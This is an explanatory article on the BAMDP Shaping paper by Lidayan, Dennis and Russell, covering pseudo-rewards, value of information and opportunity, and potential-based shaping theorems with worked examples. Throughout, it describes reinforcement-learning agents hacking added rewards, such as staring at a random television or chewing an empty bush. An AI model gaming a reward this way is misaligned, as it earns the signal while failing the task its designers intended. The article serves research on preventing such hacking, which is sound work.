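# Aly Lidayan on pseudo-reward hacking and the guarantees of BAMDP potential-based shaping

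## What is a pseudo-reward, and why does it mislead some agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the environment (a video game, say, or a simulated robot's surroundings) gives after each action. Often this *task reward* comes so rarely that trial and error fails, so designers add other rewards, called *pseudo-rewards*, to guide the agent. These often help, but sometimes the agent learns behaviour that collects the added reward but does worse at the task, which is called *pseudo-reward hacking*.

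Aly Lidayan is a computer science PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Lidayan came to Berkeley from MIT and Uber's self-driving unit and expects to finish the doctorate in 2026. The *Our People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group, still lists Lidayan as a student. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) explain why pseudo-rewards go wrong and prove which ones cannot lead to hacking. The paper first came out in September 2024 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

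"Reward hacking" often has a wider meaning than pseudo-reward hacking. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses the broader term for cases where the reward doesn't match what people want, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Pseudo-reward hacking takes the task reward as given and concerns only the rewards designers add to it.

### Returns and sparse rewards

The usual model of an agent's problem is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, the rewards along the way, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of all rewards, with the first counted in full, the second multiplied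 by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

The agent doesn't know the whole MDP, so it can't just calculate an optimal policy and has to try actions instead. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, for example, every turn earns the agent nothing until it finds the exit, so it has no reason to prefer one turn to another.

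The same problem arises with language models. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents to work from short written summaries of what they had learnt so far. A reward for success at the end of a task gives only weak guidance on what a summary should have kept, so they also rewarded the information in each summary. In a collaborative coding environment, this doubled the speed of learning per sample and cut the shortfall against models that could see the full record from 21% to 8%.

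Pseudo-rewards have two older names. *Intrinsic motivation* usually means general-purpose rewards, such as a bonus for novelty, which may depend on everything the agent has seen. *Reward shaping* tends to be task-specific, such as a reward for keeping a football-dribbling robot close to the ball. In both cases the agent learns from the *shaped return*, the discounted sum of task reward and pseudo-reward, and a policy that maximises the shaped return does not in general maximise the task return.

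Two standard examples show how a pseudo-reward can mislead an agent. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation correctly may sit in front of a blank wall forever, because the view is easy to predict. If it is instead rewarded for observations that are hard to predict, it may get stuck in front of a television that flips channels at random. The two rewards are nearly opposite, so reversing the sign of a bad pseudo-reward does not fix the problem. Explaining both failures requires a standard for good exploration.

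### Learning as a decision problem

Lidayan and colleagues base their standard on the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, or BAMDP, an idea that dates to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. The agent does not know which MDP it is in, but it has a prior, which assigns a probability to each MDP it might face. Everything it has observed so far (states, actions and task rewards) is its *history*, written h. A BAMDP state combines the physical state s with h. The reward for an action is its average reward across the MDPs that remain possible, weighted by their probability given h. Each step takes the agent to a new s and a longer h.

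This turns learning in an unknown world into an ordinary MDP with a much larger set of states. A policy for the BAMDP specifies an action for every possible history, which is what a learning algorithm does. So the best policy is the best learning algorithm for that prior, called the *Bayes-optimal algorithm*. Its return is counted from the first step, so it includes the effects of early mistakes.

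The paper's example is a caterpillar that has just hatched on a weed next to a bush. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step, and moving between the plants subtracts 5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, so nine times out of ten the bush gives nothing, but one time in ten it gives 150 per bite. The caterpillar knows these odds and has a discount factor of γ = 0.95. It must decide whether to check the bush.

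Eating at the weed forever is worth 21 × 20 = 420. If the caterpillar goes to the bush instead, it loses 5 on the way and then takes a bite. With probability 0.1 it finds food and stays, which is worth 150 × 20 = 3,000. With probability 0.9 it gets nothing, loses another 5 walking back, and eats weed from then on. Counting from the wasted bite, that is worth −5 × 0.95 + 420 × 0.95², or about 374. The average value at the first bite is therefore 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374, or about 637. One step earlier, at the weed, the plan is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600. This is more than 420, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar tries the bush.

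The caterpillar makes the trip to the bush even though it will probably find nothing there. The trip is worthwhile because the caterpillar can act on what it finds. If it had to stay at the bush whatever it found, the trip would be worth only 280 and the weed would be the better choice.

Whether the caterpillar should explore also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.8, staying at the weed is worth 105 and the trip about 100.5, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar stays, and one time in ten it misses a much better meal nearby. Lidayan and colleagues note in a footnote that a Bayes-optimal algorithm explores only when it expects to gain by it, so it does not always end up with the best policy for the MDP it is in.

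### The value of information and the value of opportunity

The value of a BAMDP state depends partly on where the agent is and partly on what it has learnt. Write V*(s, h) for the highest expected return available from physical state s with history h, and h₀ for the starting history, when the agent has only its prior. Lidayan and colleagues then split the value in two:

- The *value of opportunity* (VOO) is V*(s, h₀), what it is worth to be in s having learnt nothing.
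- The *value of information* (VOI) is V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀), the change in that worth due to what the agent has learnt.

The two add up to V*(s, h). For a caterpillar at the bush, the VOO is the 637 from above. The VOI depends on what the first bite turned up:

| What the caterpillar has learnt | Probability | Value at the bush | VOO | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bush has food | 0.1 | 3,000 | 637 | +2,363 |
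| The bush is empty | 0.9 | 394 | 637 | −243 |
| Average | | 655 | 637 | +18 |

(The 394 is the value of walking back to the weed: −5 + 0.95 × 420.) The paper gives the returns but not these VOI figures, which follow from them by subtraction. Despite the name "value of information", bad news can have negative VOI. A caterpillar that knows the bush is empty makes better decisions than one that doesn't, but it expects a lower return.

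The average is small because the 637 already includes the value of learning from the first bite. Knowing the answer on arrival saves the caterpillar that one bite if the bush is empty. That saving is worth about 20 and occurs nine times out of ten, which gives the average of 18.

Information can also have no value. Watching a random television lengthens an agent's history, but if nothing it saw helps it earn more task reward, the VOI is zero. Lidayan and colleagues contrast this with exploring a new section of a maze and finding no reward there, which they count as positive VOI because it leaves a smaller area to search. This reasoning is plausible when the reward must be somewhere in the maze, so that ruling out one place makes the others more likely, but it doesn't apply to the caterpillar, which has nowhere else to look.

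### Learners that ignore their own future learning

Planning through every possible history is intractable for all but small problems, and the common algorithms don't attempt it. Lidayan and colleagues model these algorithms, including policy-gradient methods and Q-learning, as *certainty-equivalent* learners. At each step, such a learner finds the policy that is best on average under its current beliefs, assuming those beliefs won't change, and takes one action from it. It then updates its beliefs and repeats the process.

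A certainty-equivalent caterpillar with the correct prior compares fixed policies. It chooses the weed because eating weed forever is worth 420, compared with 280 for going to the bush and staying there and −100 for walking back and forth without eating. Eating weed teaches it nothing new, so it makes the same choice at every later step and never finds out about the bush.

The caterpillar would not take even one bite if someone put it on the bush. It estimates that walking back to the weed is worth 394 and staying to eat is worth 300. It values a single bite followed by a return to the weed at 0.1 × 150 + 0.95 × 394, or about 389 (the paper prints 369, apparently an addition error). The true value of that bite is 637, because the caterpillar would change its plan if it found food.

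In practice, engineers reduce this problem by making the agent act at random some of the time. This produces some exploration but doesn't direct the agent toward useful information.

Lidayan and colleagues measure the effect of this misjudgement by adapting the performance difference lemma of Sham Kakade and John Langford to the BAMDP. A learner's *regret* is the expected return it loses compared with the Bayes-optimal algorithm. The lemma equates regret with the expected discounted sum, over the steps the learner takes, of the gap between the value of the best available action and the value of the action it chose.

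For a caterpillar on the weed, the best action is to go to the bush, which is worth 600. Taking one more bite of weed first is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600 = 591, only 9 less. But the certainty-equivalent caterpillar makes this small mistake at every step. With discounting, the losses add up to 9 × 20 = 180, the difference between going to the bush (600) and staying on the weed forever (420).

The lemma also implies that a wrong estimate does no harm unless it changes which action the agent ranks highest. A pseudo-reward therefore needn't be an accurate measure of anything, as long as it leads the agent to choose the right action. Suppose a designer gives the caterpillar a bonus of 150 for its first bite at the bush. Going to the bush and staying there now looks worth −5 + 0.95 × (150 + 300) = 422.5, just more than the 420 for the weed. The certainty-equivalent caterpillar goes to the bush, takes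 a bite, and from then on acts as the Bayes-optimal one would.

Now suppose the designer gives the same bonus for every bite. A caterpillar that stays at an empty bush gets a further shaped return of 3,000, far more than it would get from the weed, so it will chew on bare twigs forever while earning no task reward. This is an example of pseudo-reward hacking, because the caterpillar keeps earning the full bonus even though only its first bite at the bush gave it any information.

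### What pseudo-rewards signal

On a personal site, Lidayan describes pseudo-rewards as signals of the value of the agent's state, where that state includes past experience. In this account, existing pseudo-rewards differ in which part of the value they signal, and in whether they draw the agent towards something it undervalues or push it away from something it overvalues.

Prediction-error rewards signal the value of information (VOI). They reward the agent for observations that its world model predicted badly, on the assumption that a bad prediction means there is something to learn. This works when the surprises are mostly relevant to the task and go away with experience. Neither condition holds for a television that keeps changing channels, because its images don't matter for the task and remain surprising however long the agent watches.

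Goal-proximity rewards signal high VOO and have nothing to do with information. If the goal is in plain sight from the start, walking up to it gives the agent no new information but is still the right thing to do. A newly initialised agent lacks this knowledge and would have to find the reward by chance. The designer has the knowledge, but it is hard to program into a neural network before training, so the designer can convey it by rewarding each step closer to the goal.

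Surprise minimisation takes reward away from the agent when its surroundings become unpredictable, which signals that such places have low VOO. This is sensible for a driverless car near erratic drivers, because the car would otherwise have to learn this from accidents. But Lidayan and colleagues imagine the car as a taxi with passengers who want to go to Times Square. If the changing advertisements count as surprise, the taxi will make detours around a safe and popular destination. The agent at the blank wall is likewise avoiding unpredictability that is harmless.

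Some pseudo-rewards combine two signals, and the most interesting of these is *empowerment*, which measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what happens next. (The idea is still in use: Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose it for evaluating language-model agents.) Formally it is the mutual information between the action a and the next state s′, given the present state s:

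I(s′; a | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In a 2015 experiment by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende, agents facing predators or advancing lava hid or walled themselves in, even in a tiny corner. This fits poorly with the usual reading that empowerment draws agents to positions of maximum influence, such as the middle of a room or a junction of corridors.

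Lidayan and colleagues interpret each term of the formula separately. The first, H(a | s), is large when the agent tries many different actions, so it rewards exploration and signals VOI. This leads the agent to try placing a barricade. The second term, H(a | s, s′), is subtracted, and it measures how uncertain one remains about the action after seeing its result. Once lava has engulfed the agent, its actions make no difference, so the result gives no information about which action it took and the amount subtracted is largest. The term therefore pushes the agent away from states with low VOO. Together, the two terms explain why an agent would choose the corner.

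### When the signal is wrong

The paper argues that a pseudo-reward misleads an agent when it tracks VOI or VOO poorly. In front of the television, prediction error stays high even though the VOI is zero. In Times Square, surprise is high, but the VOO is no lower than elsewhere. How well a pseudo-reward works depends on how well it suits the environment, so it can succeed in one domain and fail in the next. Information gain, a bonus for how much the agent learns about its environment, works well when everything there is to learn is useful, but distracts the agent when most of it is irrelevant.

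A pseudo-reward can mislead an agent by being too large, even if it encourages useful behavior. An entropy bonus rewards an agent for varying its actions, which helps when the agent keeps repeating the same ones. But if the bonus is too large compared with the task reward, the agent behaves so randomly that it rarely gets anywhere new. Lidayan and colleagues mention a robot that damages itself by overextending its joints because the bonus for variety outweighs the penalty for the damage.

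This explains both the wall and the television, but it is easier to apply after an agent has failed than before. Calculating the true VOI requires a prior and a solution to the BAMDP, which is feasible for a caterpillar with two plants but not for a large video game. The paper also classifies existing pseudo-rewards by reasoning about them, without measuring how closely each one follows VOI or VOO in practice. A designer can still ask which of the two values a new bonus is supposed to represent, then look for anything in the environment that would let the agent collect the bonus without increasing that value.

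## Which pseudo-rewards leave the best learning algorithm unchanged?

A designer who cannot calculate the value of information can still rule out some kinds of hacking by giving the pseudo-reward a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out this form for ordinary MDPs in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Lidayan and colleagues, including Russell, extended it from policies to learning algorithms.

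### Rewarding differences in potential

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) simplifies the example in slides on Ng's paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, so a step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. A step forward and a step back together give 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat them forever and collect more than the 100 it would get for reaching the goal.

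The remedy is to give every state a score, its *potential* φ, and to pay the agent for changes in the score. If successive places on the road have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now incurs a penalty of 3. A step forward and a step back together cost 2, as they did before the designer added anything. With a discount factor γ, the pseudo-reward for moving from s to s′ is

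F = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Suppose the agent goes from s to s′ and then straight back. It receives a pseudo-reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for the first step and γφ(s) − φ(s′) for the second, which is discounted by γ because it comes one step later. The φ(s′) terms cancel, leaving a total of γ²φ(s) − φ(s). The agent would receive the same total by staying at s for two steps, so the trip earns it no extra pseudo-reward.

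The same cancellation leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Shaping lowers the optimal value of every action available in state s by the same amount, φ(s), so the best action stays the best. This holds for any φ, but a good choice speeds up learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which suggests using an estimate of that value. For example, in a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, the expected number of moves to the goal is roughly the distance divided by 0.8, and the designer can use the negative of that number as the potential.

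### Potentials that depend on the history

A potential on states can't reward an agent for what it has learnt, because an agent may return to the same state knowing much more. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the whole history h. A *BAMDP potential-based shaping function*, or BAMPF, is a pseudo-reward of the form

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ is the history after t steps and hₜ₋₁ is the same history one step earlier.

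One of the paper's examples sets φ(h) to the number of different states the agent has visited. With γ = 0.99, an agent that has visited ten states gets a pseudo-reward of 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89 for entering a new state and 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 for entering one it has already visited. A potential that depends only on the current state couldn't do this, because whether a state is new depends on the agent's past.

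Designers can convert an existing pseudo-reward by using whatever it measures as the potential, φ. For information gain, φ is the agent's certainty about how its environment works. For subgoals, φ is the number completed. For an entropy bonus, φ is the variety of actions in the history. The conversion changes what the agent is rewarded for. For example, an ordinary entropy bonus rewards the agent at every step while it keeps varying its actions, whereas the converted one mainly rewards increases in variety.

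Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015) had already used potentials of this kind in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. Their potential depends on the physical state and the agent's beliefs. One version samples several possible MDPs from those beliefs, solves each one, and averages the optimal values, weighted by how probable each MDP is. Shaping significantly improved learning in standard test problems. But the potentials cancelled out under one natural way of initialising the search algorithm, which then searched exactly as it would have without shaping.

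Kim and colleagues extended the invariance result from MDPs to BAMDPs by observing that a BAMDP is an MDP whose state includes beliefs. They gave no separate proof. They also assumed that the agent knows the reward function, so it learns nothing new from the rewards it receives.

In the setting of Lidayan and colleagues, the agent may have to learn the rewards too, so they are part of the history and therefore of the BAMDP state. Changing a task reward also changes the states that follow it, which complicates reasoning about the effects of changing rewards. Lidayan and colleagues include only task rewards in the history. They leave out pseudo-rewards because the designer's formula is fixed from the start, so a pseudo-reward gives the agent no information about which MDP it is in. Adding a pseudo-reward therefore doesn't change the BAMDP's states or transition probabilities.

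### Why a BAMPF is safe

Their main result, Theorem 4.2, states that being a BAMPF is necessary and sufficient for a pseudo-reward to guarantee, for every BAMDP, that the best algorithm for the shaped return is also Bayes-optimal for the task.

To prove sufficiency, write G for the task return and G′ for the shaped return. Over the first T steps, the pseudo-rewards add

[γφ(h₁) − φ(h₀)] + γ[γφ(h₂) − φ(h₁)] + γ²[γφ(h₃) − φ(h₂)] + …

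The term γφ(h₁) in the first bracket cancels −γφ(h₁) from the second. The term γ²φ(h₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. Only the two ends of the sum survive:

γᵀφ(h_T) − φ(h₀).

If the agent runs forever and γᵀφ(h_T) shrinks to zero, then

E[G′] = E[G] − φ(h₀).

The potential φ(h₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every learning algorithm's expected return. The algorithm with the highest expected shaped return therefore also has the highest expected task return.

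The proof relies on the discounted final potential going to zero, which happens whenever φ is bounded and γ is below 1. It may not happen in a task that stops after a fixed number of steps, as Grześ (2017) shows for ordinary MDPs in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, an agent chooses between an exit with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and an exit with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent gets a shaped reward of 1,000γ at the first exit and 100 + 10γ at the second, so it prefers the first for any γ above about 0.1.

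Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, so that the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) still requires this for tasks of finite length.

The vanishing term matters more than the definition suggests. The definition puts no limit on φ, and without a limit every pseudo-reward fits the form. Given any bonus F, a designer can start with φ(h₀) = 0 and set

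φ(hₜ) = [F(hₜ) + φ(hₜ₋₁)] / γ.

Rearranging gives F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁), as the definition requires. But γᵀφ(h_T) is now the discounted sum of all the bonuses so far, which doesn't vanish and depends on what the agent did. Even the bonus that kept the caterpillar chewing bare twigs would count as a BAMPF. The theorem therefore needs the added condition that the discounted potential vanishes, an unstated assumption in its proof.

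With that condition, a BAMPF's discounted pseudo-rewards from any history h onwards add up to −φ(h), whatever the agent does. The agent can change when it receives them, but not their total.

### Why other pseudo-rewards can mislead

To prove necessity, Lidayan and colleagues take a pseudo-reward F that isn't a BAMPF and construct a problem in which F makes the wrong action look best. They adapt the argument Ng and colleagues used for MDPs.

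They first define a potential for F. For any history h, let φ(h) be minus the discounted pseudo-rewards the agent would collect by repeating one particular action, a, which pays no task reward and always leads to the same state. If F were a BAMPF, this potential would reproduce it. Since it isn't, there must be some step at which the two disagree. Suppose this step starts from history h₁, with the agent taking another action, b, and receiving task reward r. Call the resulting history h₂. The disagreement is

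Δ = F(h₂) − [γφ(h₂) − φ(h₁)].

Now consider an MDP with a single decision, at the start. Action a pays r + Δ/2 and action b pays r. After either one, the agent can only repeat a for no further task reward. The agent knows all this, so there is nothing to explore. The returns are:

| First action | Task return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| a | r + Δ/2 | r + Δ/2 − φ(h₁) |
| b | r | r + Δ − φ(h₁) |

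If Δ is positive, a is better for the task by Δ/2, but b has the higher shaped return by the same margin. If Δ is negative, b is better for the task, but a has the higher shaped return. For instance, suppose F is 1 for entering one particular state and 0 otherwise. Then Δ is 1 at the step into that state. If a gives a reward of 0.5 and b gives no reward but leads to the bonus state, even an agent with perfect knowledge of the problem chooses b.

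The proof has a gap, however. It calculates the pseudo-rewards after action a as if a gave a reward of 0, when in the constructed MDP it gives r + Δ/2. This makes no difference if F doesn't depend on the task rewards in the history, as with a count of visited states, but otherwise the claim can fail. For example, a pseudo-reward equal to half of each task reward multiplies every return by 1.5, so it never changes which algorithm is best, yet in general it isn't a BAMPF with a vanishing final potential. Ng and colleagues allow for this kind of change separately, listing positive linear transformations of the reward in their abstract as safe alongside potential-based ones.

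Necessity also means only that a non-BAMPF misleads an optimal learner in *some* problem. The one-time bonus of 150 for the caterpillar's first bite at the bush is not a BAMPF, because the total bonus depends on whether the caterpillar ever goes there. With γ = 0.95, the bonus does no harm, because the Bayes-optimal caterpillar goes to the bush anyway. With γ = 0.8, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar stays at the weed, but the bonus adds 120 to the value of the trip. A caterpillar that maximises the shaped return therefore goes to the bush and loses about 4.5 in expected task return.

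A designer who knows enough about a task may therefore use a non-BAMPF safely. Forbes (2025) proves in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that some rewards outside the potential form preserve optimal policies. But the BAMPF form offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing the task.

### Learners that are not quite optimal

A BAMPF lowers every algorithm's expected return by the same φ(h₀), so it leaves the differences between algorithms unchanged. An algorithm within ε of the best shaped return is therefore also within ε of the best task return. This matters in practice because Bayes-optimal algorithms are rarely attainable.

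Lidayan and colleagues prove a second result for algorithms that look only k steps ahead. Such an algorithm maximises its expected return over k steps and ignores everything after that. The potentials no longer cancel completely, because γᵏφ(hₖ) is left over at the horizon and may tempt the algorithm towards a history with a high potential. Its regret on the task is at most

2γᵏ(φmax + Rmax · γ/(1 − γ)),

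where φmax and Rmax are the largest absolute values of the potential and the task reward. The φmax part covers the leftover potential. The Rmax part covers rewards beyond the horizon, which a k-step planner would neglect even without shaping.

With γ = 0.9, k = 50, φmax = 10 and Rmax = 1, the bound is about 0.2, so the algorithm loses at most about 2% of the highest possible task return, which is 10. Shaping accounts for about half of the bound. With k = 10, the bound rises to about 13, which is too large to be much use because returns can only range from −10 to 10. The guarantee is stronger the further ahead the algorithm plans.

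### A test on two slot-machine arms

Researchers can find a good learning algorithm automatically by using a *meta-learner*, a system that trains an agent across many tasks until the agent is good at learning new ones. Lidayan and colleagues tested Theorem 4.2 in this setting, on a problem that Jane Wang and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each task has two slot-machine arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and another that does so with probability 0.1. The better arm varies randomly between tasks, and the agent gets ten pulls in each task.

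The agent is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. Its inputs are the last arm it pulled, the reward from that pull and the number of pulls remaining. After ten pulls, it gets a new pair of arms. The meta-learner is A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts the network to increase its expected return over the ten pulls. Only A2C receives the pseudo-rewards.

Without shaping, the agents at first explore too much, and A2C only gradually teaches them to settle on one arm. Lidayan and colleagues tried to speed this up by encouraging agents to stick with the first arm that paid out. They compared three conditions, with ten training runs each:

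- With no pseudo-reward, the agents slowly learnt to try fewer arms.
- With a BAMPF whose potential was the number of pulls of the first winning arm, the agents learnt this sooner and reached low regret sooner. They still converged on the optimal strategy.
- With that same number of pulls as a direct bonus, the agents stuck too firmly to the first winner and never reached the optimal regret.

(Regret here is the expected payout lost compared with pulling the better arm all ten times, so random choice has a regret of 4. Even the best learner has some regret, because its first pull is a guess.)

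The direct bonus fails when the poor arm happens to produce the first win, which occurs on the first pull in one task in twenty. A good learner should switch after one win and two losses, because the odds are then nine to one that it has the poor arm. But each further pull of the arm that won first raises the bonus, to 2, then 3, and eventually 10. If the agent switches, the count and the bonus both stay at 1.

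A2C uses a discount factor of 0.8. Suppose the poor arm pays on the first pull, and compare staying for all ten pulls with switching at once:

| Form of pseudo-reward | Total if it stays | Total if it switches | Task reward gained by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bonus | 16.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| BAMPF | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

With the direct bonus, switching gains 2.8 in expected task reward but loses about 12.5 in bonus. Even an agent certain that it had the poor arm would get a higher shaped return by staying. A bonus a fifth as large would have avoided this failure, because switching would then lose only 2.5 in bonus. But the designer would have to find the right size for every new task, whereas a BAMPF's total stays the same at any size.

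The BAMPF totals are zero because the count starts at zero and Lidayan and colleagues set the final potential to zero, as Grześ recommends. An agent that keeps pulling the first winner gets a pseudo-reward of 0.8 for the first pull, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The pseudo-reward is negative from the sixth pull onwards and is −9 for the last. After discounting, the pseudo-rewards add up to exactly zero. The early bonuses can still influence a meta-learner that hasn't yet learnt to predict the later penalties.

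The experiment illustrates both halves of the theorem, but only on a problem with two arms and ten pulls. It doesn't show how much a BAMPF would help a meta-learner on a harder problem, where a good potential would also be harder to find.

### What the meta-learning result covers

Theorem 4.2 compares whole learning algorithms, so it is most directly useful for a meta-learner that searches among them. If the pseudo-rewards are BAMPFs, a meta-learner that finds the best algorithm for the shaped return has also found the best one for the task. The agent it trains doesn't need to see the pseudo-rewards. For instance, a bonus for information gain can lead the meta-learner to produce agents that seek information by habit while observing only task rewards.

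In much existing work that combines pseudo-rewards with meta-learning, the system learns the pseudo-reward and then gives it to ordinary agents. Lidayan and colleagues found few earlier studies that instead used pseudo-rewards to guide the meta-learner. Their theorem gives no guarantee if a neural network outputs the bonus directly. If the network outputs a bounded potential φ and the designer calculates the bonus as γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁), the bonus is a BAMPF and the theorem applies, regardless of how the network produces φ.

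Most reinforcement learning agents practise one task over many episodes to find a good policy for it, rather than searching over learning algorithms. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues prove a separate theorem with a stricter condition on the potential.

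## When does an ordinary agent still end with the best policy?

Each *episode* ends after some number of steps, and the agent then returns to the start. An ordinary agent gradually changes its policy to get a higher shaped return per episode, so the guarantee in Theorem 4.2, which concerns returns over a whole lifetime, doesn't cover it. A BAMPF that is harmless over a lifetime can still give a bad policy a higher shaped return per episode than a good one.

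### Potential left over at the end of an episode

Suppose an episode lasts N steps. Write h_start for the agent's history when the episode begins and h_end for its history when the episode stops. The potentials in between cancel, so the episode's pseudo-rewards add up to

γᴺφ(h_end) − φ(h_start).

Every policy begins the episode with the same history, so φ(h_start) is the same for all of them, but φ(h_end) depends on what the agent does. Over a lifetime, φ(h_end) cancels out, because the next episode begins from h_end and its shaping rewards subtract φ(h_end). An agent that compares policies by their returns in a single episode doesn't count that subtraction.

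For example, suppose the potential is the agent's latest prediction error, which is 10 in front of a randomly changing television and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.95 and episodes of eight steps, a policy that ends the episode at the television has a leftover potential of 0.95⁸ × 10, or about 6.6. The agent will prefer this policy to any that ends elsewhere and earns less than 6.6 more task reward. The error falls when the agent looks away and rises when it looks back, so the same incentive returns in every episode. Lidayan and colleagues note that this potential would be fine for a meta-learner but not for an ordinary agent.

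Grześ's remedy, setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode, would remove the leftover. But it would also take back all the extra reward the agent had received for learning something new, so an agent that added up its rewards correctly would have no extra reason to explore. Lidayan and colleagues instead keep the leftover and restrict the potential so that the temptation eventually fades.

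### Potentials that level off

Theorem 4.3 requires a potential that is bounded and never decreases during training. It guarantees that, for any ε > 0, there is a training step H after which a policy that maximises the shaped return has a task return within ε of the best possible.

The introduction to *BAMDP Shaping* describes this as preserving the optimal policy at convergence, which is slightly stronger than what the theorem states. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) puts the theorem in a weaker class than Theorem 4.2 because it guarantees eventual approximate optimality, not exact recovery of the best policy. The difference disappears if the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, because ε can then be smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so that only the best is within ε of optimal.

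Some natural potentials meet both requirements. In a maze with finitely many states, the number of different states the agent has visited never falls and cannot exceed the total number of states. The agent's certainty about its environment may not qualify, because a surprising observation can reduce it. The number of different pictures an agent has seen on a television never falls, but if the television has endless new pictures, the number has no upper limit and the agent can raise it in every episode.

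Lidayan and colleagues illustrate a suitable potential with an agent that pulls one of 100 levers at each step. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. Once it has tried k levers, pulling a new one gives a pseudo-reward of 0.9(k + 1) − k = 0.9 − 0.1k, and pulling an old one gives 0.9k − k = −0.1k.

| Levers tried so far | Pseudo-reward for a new lever | Pseudo-reward for an old lever |
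|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 20 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| 99 | −9.0 | −9.9 |
| 100 | none left | −10.0 |

Most of these numbers are negative, but pulling a new lever always gives 0.9 more than pulling an old one. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gives a pseudo-reward of −10, so only the task reward distinguishes the levers.

Trying a new lever also lowers each later pseudo-reward by 0.1. After discounting, these reductions add up to 0.9, which is what the agent gained. An agent that foresaw them would have no net reason to prefer new levers, as Theorem 4.2 requires. But an agent that estimates the value of each lever without tracking how many it has tried doesn't foresee the reductions, so it is drawn to new levers.

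Lidayan and colleagues compared this BAMPF with an entropy bonus over 32 training runs, using a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which estimates the value of each action with a neural network. The agents' first 20 pulls were all random, and the random share then fell to 5% over the next 100 pulls. These random pulls alone reach about half the levers on average.

The entropy bonus was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. The appendix prints the formula with a minus sign, which would penalize variety and is presumably a mistake. With natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers earns a bonus of about 23, while pulling the same lever ten times earns none. This difference doesn't shrink as an agent learns about the levers, and the agents kept switching between them.

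### The proof

Take a policy p that maximises the shaped return at some point in training, and any other policy q. Let P and Q be the expected potentials at the end of an episode under p and q. Both policies lose the same φ(h_start), and p has at least as high a shaped return as q, so

task return of p ≥ task return of q − γᴺ(P − Q).

The pseudo-reward can therefore make p look better than it is only to the extent that p ends with a higher potential than q.

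Because the potential never decreases, Q is at least φ(h_start). If the potential could fall, the agent might avoid a policy that was best for the task just because it lowered the potential.

A bounded quantity that never decreases must level off, by the monotone convergence theorem. After some training step H, the potential therefore rises by less than ε over any later episode the agent plays. If the agent follows p, then P is less than φ(h_start) + ε, so P − Q is less than ε. Policy p then falls short of q by less than γᴺε, which is at most ε. This holds for every q, including the best policy for the task.

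The argument limits how many episodes the potential can tempt the agent in, but not when those episodes occur. A potential that runs from 0 to 10 can rise by 0.5 or more in at most 20 episodes. Those episodes might all come early, or the agent might practise for a long time before it finds something new, so H exists but the designer doesn't know it in advance.

The same inequality gives a limit that doesn't depend on H, although the paper doesn't state it. P can't exceed the potential's upper bound φmax, so at any point in training a policy that maximises the shaped return loses at most

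γᴺ(φmax − φ(h_start)).

A designer who knows φmax can calculate this during training. It shrinks as the potential approaches its maximum and is smaller for longer episodes.

### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on all episodes having the same length. Suppose the potential has levelled off at 10, with γ = 0.99. A 200-step episode has a leftover potential of 1.3, while a 100-step episode has 3.7. Even though the potential no longer changes, the agent can gain about 2.3 by stopping early, for example by dying in a game where death ends the episode.

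Lidayan and colleagues correct for this by adding the missing pseudo-rewards at the last step, as if the episode had continued to its full length with the history frozen. In this example, each missing step has a pseudo-reward of −0.1. Including these makes the leftover 1.3 no matter when the episode ends.

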